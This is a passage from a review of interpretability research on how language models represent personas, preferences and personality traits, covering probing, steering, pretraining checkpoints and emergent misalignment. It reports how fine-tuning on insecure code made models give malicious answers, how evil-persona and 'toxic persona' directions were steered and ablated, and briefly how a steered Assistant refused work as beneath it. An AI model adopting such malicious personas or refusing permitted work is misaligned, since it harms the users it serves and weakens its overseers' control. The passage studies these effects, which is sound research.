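The researchers then told Gemma to be Damien Kross, who enjoys cruelty for its own sake. The result should depend on what $w$ tracks:

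| What $w$ tracks | Harmful minus benign, Assistant | Harmful minus benign, evil persona | Correlation with evil persona's utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the Assistant likes | Negative | Negative | About −0.15 |
| What the active persona likes | Negative | Positive | Strongly positive |
| Something only the Assistant uses | Negative | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| Observed in Gemma | −4.52 | +1.15 | +0.243 |

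To get the harmful-minus-benign differences, the researchers paired 500 harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topics. They supplied an answer that carried out each request and took a reading at the end of the answer. For the last column, they measured the evil persona's own choices. Its utilities correlated with the Assistant's at −0.146, so a probe that matched the Assistant's utilities perfectly would also have scored −0.146.

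Both observed signs favour the view that $w$ tracks what the active persona likes, but both values are small. The difference of +1.15 is about a quarter of the size of the Assistant's, and a correlation of 0.243 accounts for only 6% of the variance. The difference clearly changed sign only in Gemma at the end of the supplied answer. At the end of the user's message in Gemma, and at both positions in Qwen, it shrank towards zero without changing sign.

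A persona prompt also changes the text, which could alter the readings even if the model had no preferences. As a control, Gilg and colleagues trained a second probe to predict the same utilities from the embeddings of a separate text encoder. The encoder's harmful-minus-benign difference went from −3.23 under the Assistant to −1.01 under the evil persona. This shift of 2.22 was about 40% as large as Gemma's, but the difference stayed negative. The wording of the conversation therefore probably explains part of the change in Gemma but not the reversal. The encoder is a fairly demanding control, since its readings for true and false statements did reverse when a prompt called for lies.

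The preference vector also responds to much smaller changes. In one test, the researchers edited one sentence of a ten-sentence biography so that the character found TED talks on AI either fascinating or painfully dull. When they compared the two versions, the probe ranked the matching task first out of 50 in 36 of 40 cases on Gemma and 26 of 28 on Qwen.

To see whether this sharing extends beyond the evil persona, Gilg and colleagues added a mathematician, a strategist, a contrarian, a slacker and Aura, a character that claims to be conscious. They trained a probe on each of the seven personas, including the Assistant, and tested it on the other six. In all 42 combinations, the probe predicted the new persona's utilities better than the training persona's utilities did. The correlations averaged about 0.44. A probe's accuracy on its own persona poorly predicted how well it transferred. The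 slacker's probe predicted its own persona best and the others worst, while the contrarian's did the opposite.

The probes also retain a strong bias towards the persona they come from. In the 30 combinations that don't involve the Assistant, the predictions correlated at 0.67 with the training persona's utilities and at only 0.43 with those of the active persona. We can think of a prediction as a mixture:

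$$\hat\mu \approx a\,\mu_{\text{training}} + b\,\mu_{\text{active}}$$

The Assistant's probe has a correlation of 0.243 on the evil persona. With both sets of utilities scaled to the same variance, this implies that $b$ is about 0.4 times $a$ if the mixture is exact, and a larger multiple if the predictions contain noise. The active persona clearly affects the reading, but the persona used in training probably affects it more.

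### The same push in different characters

In Gemma, $w$ also strongly affects choices. The researchers added it to the tokens describing one task and subtracted it from those describing the other. Going from strong steering against a task to strong steering in its favour raised the Assistant's chance of choosing it from about 1% to 99%. For the six prompted personas, the average chance rose from about 5% to 95%. Steering could even make the evil persona choose a benign task over a harmful one, which is evidence against the idea that $w$ only strengthens obedience to the persona prompt.

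The result differed when the researchers steered Gemma while it answered open-ended questions. Without steering, a judge rated the evil persona's answers to questions about itself 3.14 for evilness on average, and moderate steering raised this to 4.9. The Assistant's answers stayed close to 1, the lowest rating, at every strength. However, with strong steering in the positive direction, the Assistant turned down work that it described as beneath it.

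The preference vector seems to work a little like the word "home", which has one meaning but refers to a different house for each speaker. The vector could mean roughly "what I favour" in every role, even though the things favoured change with the role. Someone who tested it only on the Assistant might reasonably call it a harmlessness direction and would then misread the evil persona.

This interpretation doesn't require every persona to have the same vector. The probes that Gilg and colleagues trained on the seven personas had an average cosine of only 0.09 with one another. This is weak evidence that each persona has a separate code, because a cosine treats all directions in activation space as equally important, while activations vary much more along some directions than others. Suppose two coordinates vary independently, with variances of 100 and 1. The directions (1, 1) and (1, −1)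 are perpendicular, but readings along them correlate at (100 − 1)/(100 + 1), or 0.98, because both mostly follow the first coordinate. The probes' successful transfer between personas is therefore stronger evidence that the personas share a code than the low cosines are that they don't.

Gemma's choices also don't depend on this one direction, $w$. When the researchers removed it from the activations, Gemma still made the same choice 98 to 99% of the time. Removing a random direction changed more choices. Other directions must carry enough information about preferences for the model to choose without $w$.

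The evidence that different roles share a direction is weaker outside Gemma. In a small trial on Qwen, steering at ordinary strength shifted choices by at most 6 percentage points, compared with 94 in Gemma, even though the probe predicted Qwen's preferences slightly better than Gemma's. Steering at up to 40 times that strength shifted Qwen's choices by at most 17 points. Gilg and colleagues mention that Qwen's architecture, which sends each token through only some of its components, may respond poorly to this kind of steering.

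Results are mixed for characters that come from fine-tuning instead of a prompt. In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe from the standard model beat the baseline for all eleven fine-tuned characters, including a malicious one. In Qwen, transfer between the Assistant and a fine-tuned sadist was close to zero both ways (−0.10 and +0.05), although a probe worked well within each. Gilg and colleagues suggest that a smaller model may represent its personas in a shared space while a larger one represents them separately. In a workshop abstract for *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, they called the representation "largely shared across personas", but the fuller paper later made the more cautious claim that some preference information transfers.

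### Extracting a trait inside another role

*Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, extracted directions for personality traits such as assertiveness again in new roles, which neither the factuality study nor the preference study did. According to its abstract, a trait's direction "depends materially on the active persona", and the differences are consistent across traits and personas. The abstract also reports that these differences correspond to differences in how steering changes behaviour and in how well probes work. It gives no effect sizes, so the change could be anything from a moderate shift to an almost unrelated direction.

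A general shift in the activations can't produce this result. If playing a pirate added the same vector $s$ to every activation, it would cancel out of the extraction formula:

$$(\bar h^+ + s) - (\bar h^- + s) = \bar h^+ - \bar h^- = v$$

If a role affected assertive and unassertive answers in the same way, it would change readings along the direction $v$ but not $v$ itself, apart from sampling noise.

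The extracted direction could change between roles even if the model had a single internal notion of assertiveness. An assertive pirate makes threats and an assertive consultant makes firm recommendations, and an average over the tokens of their answers reflects those different words. A role can also restrict one side of the contrast, since a model playing a tyrant may not write a meek answer on request.

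The reported link with steering suggests that the differences matter in practice, whatever causes them. They may matter less between languages than between roles, since steering towards the Assistant worked about as well with the English Assistant Axis as with each language's own axis.

Curved geometry is another possible cause. For example, personas might lie on a circle and become more assertive as one moves anticlockwise. At the rightmost point, the direction for "more assertive" is straight up. A sixth of the way round, it is up and to the left, with a cosine of 0.5 to the first direction. At the leftmost point, it is straight down, with a cosine of −1. Extracting the trait at these three points would give three different directions, although the trait follows one continuous path.

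Xu, Xu and Wu (2026) report in *PersonaManifold* that personas lie on a curved surface. They prompted three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with about 2,000 personas, including professionals and literary characters. They defined each persona's position as the model's average activation over 40 questions, minus the activation with no persona. They measured the distance between personas both along a straight line and along a geodesic, the shortest route through neighbouring personas, with steps in rarely used directions counting as longer.

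The comparison of the two measures used triplets of personas in which the first behaved much more like the second than like the third. In Llama 3.1 8B, straight-line distance identified the more similar persona 62.1% of the time and geodesic distance 68.2%, where guessing would give 50%. The other two models showed similar gains.

These improvements are modest, given that the researchers chose triplets with a clear right answer. Curvature also explains only part of them, because rescaling the directions in a flat space already raised Llama's figure to 64.3%. A bigger limitation for the question of changing directions is that each persona is a single point on this map. Xu and colleagues did not extract assertiveness, or any other trait, separately within each persona. Their results make the circle plausible but don't test whether it explains the differences between trait directions.

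### How much do roles share?

A separate code for every role is hard to reconcile with the preference results, because a probe trained on one persona would then say nothing about the others. A single fixed code is also unlikely. It would not explain why probes favour their training persona, or why trait directions change when researchers extract them in a new role. The simplest picture that fits both sets of results is partial sharing, in which the direction for role $p$ has a shared part $c$ and a part $d_p$ that is specific to the role:

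$$v_p = c + d_p$$

This picture is tentative. The best evidence for a shared part concerns preferences in Gemma, and the most direct evidence for a role-specific part in personality traits comes from the workshop abstract. If the formula is right, a direction built from several roles should work better in a new role than one built from a single role, because the role-specific parts partly cancel.

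The arithmetic is the same as for predicting a person's behaviour on a new occasion from an average of earlier ones. Suppose the role-specific parts are each twice as long as the shared part, and perpendicular to it and to each other. A direction from one role then has a cosine of 0.20 with the direction from a new role. Averaging over four roles raises this to 0.32, but averaging over any number of roles can't raise it above 0.45, because the average doesn't include the part specific to the new role.

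When Gilg and colleagues spread 2,000 training tasks over four personas instead of using all 2,000 with one, the average correlation with a new persona's preferences rose from 0.49 to 0.71.

In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) tried something similar with deception and sycophancy in two small Llama models. They built a deception axis by contrasting eight deceptive roles, such as a spin doctor, with seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower. For the sycophancy axis, they contrasted five roles such as a flatterer with five such as a blunt adviser. The axes detected the two behaviours with some success in ten datasets not used to build them.

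They also trained probes that used only the three main dimensions along which the roles differed. These probes usually did better on a different dataset than probes that used the full activations, but sometimes did worse on the dataset they were trained on, presumably because they lacked details that were useful only there.

Even so, the five sycophancy datasets formed two clusters, and ordinary probes worked well within a cluster but poorly between them. The role-based dimensions improved transfer between the clusters. Mahadik and Skapars leave open whether the clusters reflect different persona states in the model or the way they built the axis. Their tests mostly compare datasets rather than roles, so the results support the idea of a shared part only indirectly. A sycophancy monitor for a model that plays many characters would still need testing while the model plays them.

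## The same personality setting in different tasks

Suppose a developer uses a prompt or steering to make a model extraverted, then keeps that setting while the model chats with one user, negotiates with another and comforts a third. If the setting works like a trait in the strict sense, the model should be more outgoing in all three conversations than the same model set to be introverted, and by a similar margin. Prompts and steering act on a model in different ways, so evidence about one may not hold for the other.

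Most studies of this question use the Big Five, the standard classification of personality. Psychologists derived it with factor analysis, which groups descriptions that tend to apply to the same people. The five traits are openness (curiosity and imagination), conscientiousness (order and reliability), extraversion (sociability and energy), agreeableness (kindness and cooperation), and neuroticism (anxiety and moodiness). A questionnaire scores each trait by averaging a person's agreement with several statements. For extraversion, these include "I am the life of the party" and, with the scale reversed, "I don't talk a lot".

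### Traits set by a prompt

Han, Kwon and Gratch (2026), in *Personality Expression Across Contexts*, ran conversations between two language-model agents. One had a prompt that set a single Big Five trait high or low, and the other had no personality prompt. In small talk, the first agent answered three casual questions. In a negotiation, it played a buyer seeking a refund from a seller who wanted a bad review removed. In a group decision, the agents began with opposite rankings of five artworks to save from a museum fire and had to agree on one. In an empathy task, the first agent comforted someone, such as a person who had failed an exam again.

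A language model then rated the first agent's traits from 1 to 5. The high and low prompts produced clearly different ratings in small talk and the group decision, but weaker or partial differences in the negotiation and the empathy task. Some of this pattern may come from the rater, which had information about the task and may have treated bluntness as normal in a dispute. A separate classifier that used only the language also separated the traits best in small talk, but it did about as poorly in the group decision as in the negotiation.

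Measured by word counts, the personality setting was almost perfectly consistent across tasks. Positive emotion words made up about 10.3% of what agreeable agents wrote and 4.6% of what disagreeable ones wrote, whether the task was a refund dispute or small talk.

The agents' decisions were less consistent. The table gives the percentage of conversations that ended in agreement:

| Trait | Negotiation, high | Negotiation, low | Group decision, high | Group decision, low |
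|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0 | 0 | 90 | 50 |
| Conscientiousness | 10 | 0 | 50 | 60 |
| Extraversion | 10 | 20 | 80 | 40 |
| Agreeableness | 20 | 0 | 90 | 70 |
| Neuroticism | 0 | 10 | 90 | 30 |

Extraverted agents agreed twice as often as introverted ones about the artworks but half as often about the refund. However, every figure is a multiple of 10%, as it would be if each condition had ten conversations. In that case, the reversal for extraversion would depend on a single negotiation, and only one of the ten comparisons, neuroticism in the group decision, would be statistically significant before correcting for multiple comparisons.

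The effect of agreeableness is clearer in how much agents conceded. By the end of the negotiation, agreeable agents had given up over 40% of the refund and disagreeable ones under 10%. In the group decision, agreeable agents moved 6 to 7 points from their original ranking and disagreeable ones under 3. Adopting the partner's ranking completely would be a move of 12 points. So the agreeableness prompt had a similar effect in two quite different tasks.

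In *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models*, Nagao, Terao and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment with GPT-5.2. Each agent had one of six personality prompts (a high level of one Big Five trait, or none), one of three roles (chat partner, electronics salesperson or customer) and one of three styles (as emotional as possible, as rational as possible, or no instruction). They generated 20 English and 20 Japanese dialogues for each of the 54 combinations, 2,160 in total. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the traits from 1 to 5.

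They report how much of the variance in the English ratings each factor explains, measured by omega squared ($\omega^2$). Role and style often explained as much as the trait prompt. But a role can change an agent's rating without changing the prompt's effect. Suppose a chat partner scores 3 for extraversion without the prompt and 4 with it, and a salesperson scores 2 and 3. The salesperson role lowers both scores, but the prompt adds one point in each role. The prompt's effect is inconsistent only if the amount it adds varies between roles, which statisticians call an interaction.

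Because each analysis compares two prompt conditions (with and without the trait), we can estimate how much the prompt's effect varies across the nine combinations of role and style, relative to its average effect:

$$\frac{\text{spread of the effect}}{\text{average effect}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{\omega^2_{\text{interactions}}}{\omega^2_{\text{prompt}}}}$$

| Rated trait | Prompt | Role | Style | Interactions with the prompt | Spread / average |
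|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 31% | 25% | 4% | 19% | 0.8 |
| Conscientiousness | 7% | 9% | 41% | 12% | 1.3 |
| Extraversion | 21% | 19% | 27% | 5% | 0.5 |
| Agreeableness | 12% | 7% | 40% | 8% | 0.8 |
| Neuroticism | 68% | 8% | 5% | 10% | 0.4 |

The neuroticism and extraversion prompts had fairly consistent effects. The effect of the conscientiousness prompt varied by more than its average size, so the prompt probably did little in some combinations. The low variation for neuroticism is partly an artefact of the rating scale, because neurotic chat partners received the maximum rating in every style.

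When the researchers gave no style instruction, salespeople with different trait prompts came across much alike, except for the neurotic ones. A sales job may act as what psychologists call a strong situation, one in which people with different personalities behave similarly. The large effect of style is less surprising given that an instruction to be as rational as possible is close to an instruction to seem conscientious. Language models produced all the ratings. Those from a second judge, o3-mini, correlated strongly with the first judge's on neuroticism (0.90) but only moderately on agreeableness (0.50).

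### Traits set by steering

Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, looked for Big Five directions in Llama 3.3 70B. They had the model fill in a 50-item questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters and explain every answer. They used the answers to score each character on each trait, and the explanations as a description of the character. They then put the descriptions into prompts, asked the model ten ordinary questions and recorded its activations. For each trait, they used linear regression to find the direction that best predicts the score.

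This method uses graded scores, while the persona-vector method uses two opposite groups. The directions worked well as detectors, cleanly separating adjectives that fit a trait from adjectives that fit its opposite, although the researchers had not used those adjectives to build the directions.

Steering with the same directions was less reliable. In one test, the model chose the five statements that suited it best from a list of ten about extraversion. An extraversion direction built from activations averaged over the prompt moved the choices steadily from introverted to extraverted as the steering strength increased. A version built from the prompt's last token did not work reliably. When the prompt also described an extraverted character, steering had no observable effect at any strength, even towards introversion. Frising and Balcells also read the steered model's answers to open questions,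 such as how to handle a dissatisfied customer, and saw little change.

They added the direction only at the last token of the prompt, whereas other researchers usually steer throughout the answer. Steering at one token may be enough to change a choice from a list but too weak to affect several paragraphs. The results show only that this brief steering is less effective than an explicit description, not that personality directions fail in open-ended text.

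Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, found much stronger effects in open-ended text. They used the persona-vector method to build a direction for each end of each Big Five trait. On questions they had not used to build the directions, a judge rated the unsteered answers 45 out of 100 for being outgoing. Adding the "outgoing" direction raised this to 85, and doubling the steering strength raised it to 98. The researchers also turned a 44-item Big Five questionnaire into short scenarios, and scores for most traits rose almost linearly with steering strength.

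Steering barely changed some traits. Answers already scored 94 for being dependable, which left little room for an increase, and applying the "self-interested" direction at double strength raised the self-interest score only from 8 to 21. Feng and colleagues attribute this resistance to safety training. They also built a system for longer dialogues in which the model picks new steering strengths before each reply. Because the setting changes with each situation, this system can't show whether a fixed one would carry over.

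Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, compared steering with prompting for 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 0 to 100 for how well they showed the target behaviour:

| Type of behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Social types, such as pirates and doctors | 67.1 | 88.7 |
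| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Their explanation is that a direction can change how a model speaks but can't give it the knowledge it would need to be Marie Curie. This is plausible, but when they varied the steering strength, social types reached higher peak scores than personality traits did, which is hard to reconcile with the table.

Steered answers were also less relevant to the question, averaging 44 out of 100 across all 50 behaviours, against 79 and 82 for the two models the researchers prompted instead. A model that talks about parties whatever the user asks will score as extraverted in every task, but only because it ignores the tasks. High average trait scores are therefore weak evidence that a steered trait carries over from one task to another, unless the researchers also report that the model still did what the user asked.

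### Patterns within one kind of situation

If the same personality setting has different effects in different tasks, the differences might follow a stable if-then profile. *Beyond Static Personas* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports such patterns inside Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B.

They sorted questions into 30 topics, such as relationships and history, and had the models answer under opposite personality prompts. They looked at individual neurons, the units inside each layer, and measured how often each was active under the two prompts ($P^+$ and $P^-$). A neuron counted as a persona neuron for a topic if the two rates differed by more than 10 percentage points:

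$$|\Delta P| = |P^+ - P^-| > 0.10$$

The researchers then made a list of numbers for each topic, with the activation rates of its persona neurons and zeros for all other neurons. When they plotted these lists, topics within one trait could be as far apart as different traits. In a second analysis, answers on the same topic clustered together.

Neither result establishes an if-then profile. The difference $\Delta P$ removes any effect a topic has equally under both prompts, but the lists contain raw activation rates, which still include that effect. The cut-off adds more apparent variation. Suppose a neuron is active 60% of the time and its true $\Delta P$ is exactly at the cut-off of 0.10 on every topic. By chance, its measured $\Delta P$ will exceed the cut-off for about half the topics, so its entry will jump between 0.6 and 0. Splitting the questions on one topic in half and comparing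 the two lists would have shown how much of the distance is noise.

Wei and colleagues found the clusters using linear discriminant analysis, which uses the topic labels to find the projection that best separates the groups. Answers about relationships contain different words from answers about music, so a model with no personality would probably produce clusters too.

The steering results are better evidence that traits and topics interact. Using the topic to choose which neurons to adjust gave an average trait score of 9.59 out of 10, compared with 9.43 for a similar method that ignores topics. On a second test with 90 questions per trait, the scores were 9.26 and 9.09. The gains are small, but topic-specific neurons seem to carry some extra information about how a trait appears in text.

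Wei and colleagues also list the topics on which steered answers departed furthest from the average for each trait. Questions about history and nostalgia, for example, gave a neuroticism score of −1.64 in standard units. But each topic had only three questions, and the list includes only the highest and lowest of 30 topics for each trait. If topics made no difference and each score averaged six answers, three at each end of the trait, the scores would have a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{6}$, or 0.41. The most extreme of 30 would typically be about 0.83 from zero. The ten scores on the list are 0.94 from zero on average, so most of them could easily be due to chance.

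The experiment shows that a model's activations differ by topic and that steering can make modest use of these differences. An if-then profile would also have to distinguish individuals, as the children's profiles at the summer camp did.

### Questionnaire answers and behaviour

*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) found that models' answers to personality questionnaires were poor predictors of their behaviour across tasks. The study gave 12 models questionnaires on the Big Five and self-regulation, and tested them for risk-taking, social bias, honesty and sycophancy. Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52% of those went in the direction expected from research on people, compared with 50% expected by chance. Prompting the models to be agreeable made them describe themselves as much more agreeable but had little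 or no consistent effect on how often they gave in to a user's opinion.

The Big Five may be the wrong vocabulary for language models. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 items about things language models do, such as refusing too readily or adding disclaimers. Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times, and 151 people rated samples of the models' ordinary writing on the same qualities. Each model described itself very consistently, with correlations of at least 0.965 between runs, but the self-descriptions correlated with the human ratings at only 0.09 on average. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded.

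The human raters' judgements correlated at 0.51 with those of language-model judges, so careless rating alone doesn't explain the gap. Wordiness was a partial exception, with a correlation of 0.40 between self-description and human ratings. Contreras compared models with one another, as psychologists compare people, so these results are the most direct evidence that a model's questionnaire score poorly predicts where it stands among other models.

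More specific questions do better, at least within one conversation. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, asked 11 models about their intentions and attitudes towards a particular task, for example whether they intended to turn over cards carefully in a gambling game. They varied the temperature (a setting for how random the output is), the random seed, the system prompt and the wording, then correlated answers with behaviour across these variations within each model:

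| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |

Big Five answers predicted almost nothing in either case. For sycophancy, the questionnaire seems to have worked as a prompt. Models tended to adopt a policy, such as going along with others, when the researchers asked them to evaluate it. Without the questionnaire in the conversation, the link between answers and behaviour disappeared. Persona prompts made the models' self-descriptions more consistent across conversations, but did not create a link with behaviour in any of the nine models that had lacked one.

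Models' questionnaire answers also predict their advice poorly. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, turned questionnaire statements into 2,262 everyday dilemmas and asked 25 models what the user should do. Models that endorsed thinking before acting often recommended the impulsive option.

### Is the variation human-like adaptation?

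Han, Kwon and Gratch found variation between tasks, but conclude that their agents were adapting coherently to each task rather than fluctuating at random. They point out that people also express a trait differently in a dispute than in small talk, and that Whole Trait Theory treats such variation as part of the trait. They leave open whether the changes serve the same functions in agents as in people.

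Researchers could support this defence by showing that the same pattern returns when they repeat the tasks, and that it differs between personas or models by more than the tasks' general effect on all of them. Han, Kwon and Gratch did not report a retest, so we can't tell from their data whether the pattern is stable or an accident of one set of conversations.

Several other researchers did repeat their measurements. *Stable Personas* (2026) had models play personas of different intensity in many separate conversations, and *Measure what Matters* (2025) repeatedly tested models with assigned personas on situational choices. The results were mostly stable:

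| Study | What the researchers repeated | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nagao and colleagues | 20 dialogues from identical prompts | Differences between repeats account for 7 to 32% of the variance |
| *Stable Personas* | Conversations under identical conditions | Differences between repeats account for about 7% of the variance |
| *Measure what Matters* | The same test with the same persona | Intraclass correlations above 0.86 |
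| Taubenfeld and colleagues | 20 answers to the same dilemma | Over 90% agreement within a model, on average |
| Kocielnik and colleagues | The same task with and without the questionnaire | Correlations of 0.98 for implicit bias, 0.45 for honesty, 0.41 for the card game and −0.02 for sycophancy |

The first four rows show that a model given the same prompt again usually behaves in much the same way. That rules out pure randomness, but it is a weak retest. Nagao's salespeople were in the same electronics shop in every dialogue, so the results don't show what would happen in a car showroom. The shares of variance also depend on how different the personas are. If a study compares mild personas with extreme ones, differences between repeats will look small next to those between personas.

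The last row is not a pure retest either, because the questionnaire was present in only one of the two sessions. The average correlation for sycophancy was −0.02, but in Qwen 235B it was −0.96, so the variations that made the model conform most when the questionnaire was in view tended to make it conform least without it. Random behaviour would give a correlation near zero. The model seems to respond to context reliably, but differently with and without the questionnaire.

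Longer conversations can also change the result. In *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026), models playing students with ADHD kept describing themselves the same way, but observers saw the traits fade during unscripted conversations, though only a little during scripted ones.

Some evidence suggests that models differ from one another in lasting ways. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) gave models the same questionnaires several times, in English and Chinese. Each model's profile changed with the language but stayed recognisable. This comes closer to supporting the defence, but it concerns questionnaire answers, which predict behaviour poorly.

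Models may differ little from one another in behaviour. In Taubenfeld's study, 10 models from different families agreed with one another at least 83% of the time, even on dilemmas that divided people evenly. If nearly all models give cautious advice about one dilemma and bold advice about another, each model will show the same pattern on every retest, but the pattern won't be characteristic of any particular model.

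None of these studies repeated the test that Shoda, Mischel and Wright used at the summer camp. Repeating it with language models would require several personas or models, several kinds of task, and a second set of conversations with new disputes, new group decisions and new people to comfort.

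## What happens to persona directions during training

Training changes a model's weights, whereas conversations, roles and tasks change only the text it responds to, so anything lasting that a persona direction captures has to come from training. There is evidence that training can move the direction itself, and that it can leave the direction roughly in place and shift the model's readings along it.

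### Directions that form early in pretraining

Moskvoretskii and colleagues followed four persona directions (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) through 17 pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developers publish its intermediate versions. A model that has only been pretrained doesn't reliably follow system prompts, so the researchers described a character instead. For example, the text said that Alex intends to cause harm, and the model continued a passage about what Alex would do with a neighbour's lost wallet. The rest of the extraction used the standard method.

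Moskvoretskii and colleagues could extract persona directions after only 0.22% of pretraining. The directions may have formed even earlier, but before that point the model couldn't write coherent text that expressed the traits. The "evil" direction reached roughly its full steering effect by about 12 billion tokens, while the humour direction still barely worked at the end of pretraining. The researchers suggest that this is because evil is simple and common online, whereas humour takes more skill.

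Directions from very early checkpoints also steered the finished assistant, even though the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining.

In a space of about 4,000 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine within about 0.016 of zero, so a cosine of 0.3 between the early and final directions means they share a real component. A push of length 10 along the early direction moves the activation 3 units along the final direction and about 9.5 units perpendicular to it. If the perpendicular part has little effect on the finished model's later layers, the push works like a weaker push along the final direction. This fits the finding that directions from later checkpoints generally steered the assistant more strongly.

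The perpendicular part may also steer the model by itself, since different directions can produce the same behaviour. Someone could test this by removing the shared component from an early direction and steering with what remains. Noise may have lowered the cosine too, because fewer answers from the early checkpoints passed the judge.

Persona directions can be compared across these checkpoints only because the checkpoints come from one training run, so each inherits its coordinates from the one before. Separately trained models have unrelated activation spaces. Neighbouring checkpoints had similar directions throughout training, and most of the change happened early.

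A direction may also come to represent something different while keeping the same name. As pretraining progressed, the model's answers as the "evil" character showed sadism more often. In its "sycophantic" answers, the model became less likely to avoid responding directly to a problematic view. These changes are in the answers used to compute the directions, so they are only indirect evidence about what the directions do.

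OLMo-3's post-training had three stages, which changed how strongly steering worked:

| Stage | What the model trains on | Change in steering effect |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Example conversations | Weaker for impolite, stronger for the other three traits |
| Direct preference optimisation | Pairs of better and worse answers | Weaker for evil and sycophantic |
| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | Tasks whose answers a program can check | Slightly weaker again |

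Moskvoretskii and colleagues attribute the increase after supervised fine-tuning to directions being easier to extract from a model that follows instructions. That is plausible when the direction comes from the fine-tuned model, but it can't explain the increase they also report for "evil" when they steered with directions from pretraining.

The table covers only the effect of steering, so a model that is hard to steer towards evil could still have a higher default reading than one that is easy to steer. Some of the effects were also modest. In one comparison on the pretrained model, steering raised the average "evil" score from under 2 out of 100 to about 14.

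The researchers repeated the study on Apertus-8B, a multilingual model with different training data. They could already extract directions from its earliest available checkpoint, 1.4% of the way through pretraining. Most of these early directions still steered the post-trained model. The exception was "evil", a trait that safety researchers particularly want to track. Directions for "evil" from before 13 trillion tokens, late in pretraining, had almost no effect on the post-trained model.

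### The persona selection model

Moskvoretskii and colleagues take their results as support for the persona selection model, a theory that Marks, Lindsey and Olah named and defended in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026). The theory has two parts. During pretraining, a language model learns to simulate many characters, because predicting what people write requires some model of their goals and personalities. Post-training then selects and refines one character, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the finished system behaves.

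If this theory is right, directions for character traits should exist before post-training, and they did in OLMo-3 and Apertus. The Assistant Axis also exists in pretrained models, where, according to Marks and colleagues, it seems to represent human characters who resemble the Assistant. These findings support the theory because post-training could instead have built the Assistant from entirely new directions.

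The early directions are weaker evidence that post-training mainly *selects* a character, because post-training might use them to build a character that no pretraining text contained. Marks and colleagues add that directions inherited from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones. In that case, researchers would find mostly inherited directions even if post-training had created many others.

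The theory also predicts that training a model on an answer will make the Assistant more like the kind of character who would give that answer. In one experiment, a model trained to use archaic names for birds began to answer other questions as though it were the 19th century. For example, it said that the United States has 38 states.

### Emergent misalignment

The best-known example of this kind of generalisation is emergent misalignment, which Jan Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, and the model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. When they presented the same code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared. Nadaf (2026) notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the reported rate depends heavily on the questions. GPT-4o gave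 misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions but 6% of the time on a wider set of 48.

Marks and colleagues explain the effect as an inference about character. Someone who slips vulnerabilities into code without being asked is more likely to be malicious, so training the model to do this makes the Assistant more malicious in general. Writing insecure code is merely helpful, however, when the user asks for it. They compare this to how a child praised for bullying learns to bully, while one praised for playing a bully in a school play learns to act.

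In the LessWrong discussion *the persona selection model*, one commenter objected that the theory could have explained the opposite result equally well. Most people who write insecure code are careless, so one might expect a model trained on it to infer a careless author. One of the theory's authors replied that the examples look egregious or malicious, and the commenter answered that beginners write such code every day.

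Evidence accumulates faster than the objection assumes when all the examples seem to come from one author. Suppose one author in a thousand is malicious, and a malicious author is twice as likely as a careless one to write each example. Ten examples multiply the odds of malice by $2^{10}$, or about 1,000, which makes malice and carelessness about equally likely. After twenty, malice is about a thousand times likelier. By the same calculation, 6,000 examples should make malice nearly certain, but GPT-4o still answered most questions normally. The theory therefore explains the direction of the change but not its size.

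In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad advice. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many features, each with its own direction, and narrowed 2.1 million features down to ten that strongly controlled misalignment. The most effective was a "toxic persona" feature, which in pretraining text responded to quotations from morally questionable characters. Steering the original model towards this feature caused misalignment, and steering misaligned models away from it suppressed misalignment. After training on insecure code, fine-tuning on just 200 harmless examples removed all measured misalignment.

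Chen and colleagues, who introduced persona vectors, found a similar relationship that year. According to the summary in *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), when fine-tuning moved a model further along a persona direction, the model tended to show the corresponding trait more strongly.

Later experiments further suggest that fine-tuning uses structure already in the model. Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B process identical answers after two different system prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious. Because the answers were the same, the difference in activations reflected who was supposedly speaking. Nadaf used these differences to find a small set of directions before any harmful training, then removed those directions from the activations throughout a harmful fine-tune. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing an equal number of random directions left the rate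 at 27.5%. Adding the directions to the original model produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers.

The prevention result has a large drawback, because the model also stopped giving the bad advice it was being trained on. Perhaps the intervention left it unable to represent any bad character. When Nadaf removed the directions only after training, misalignment fell by just 36%. In this one model, the directions seem to matter more for forming the disposition than for expressing it later.

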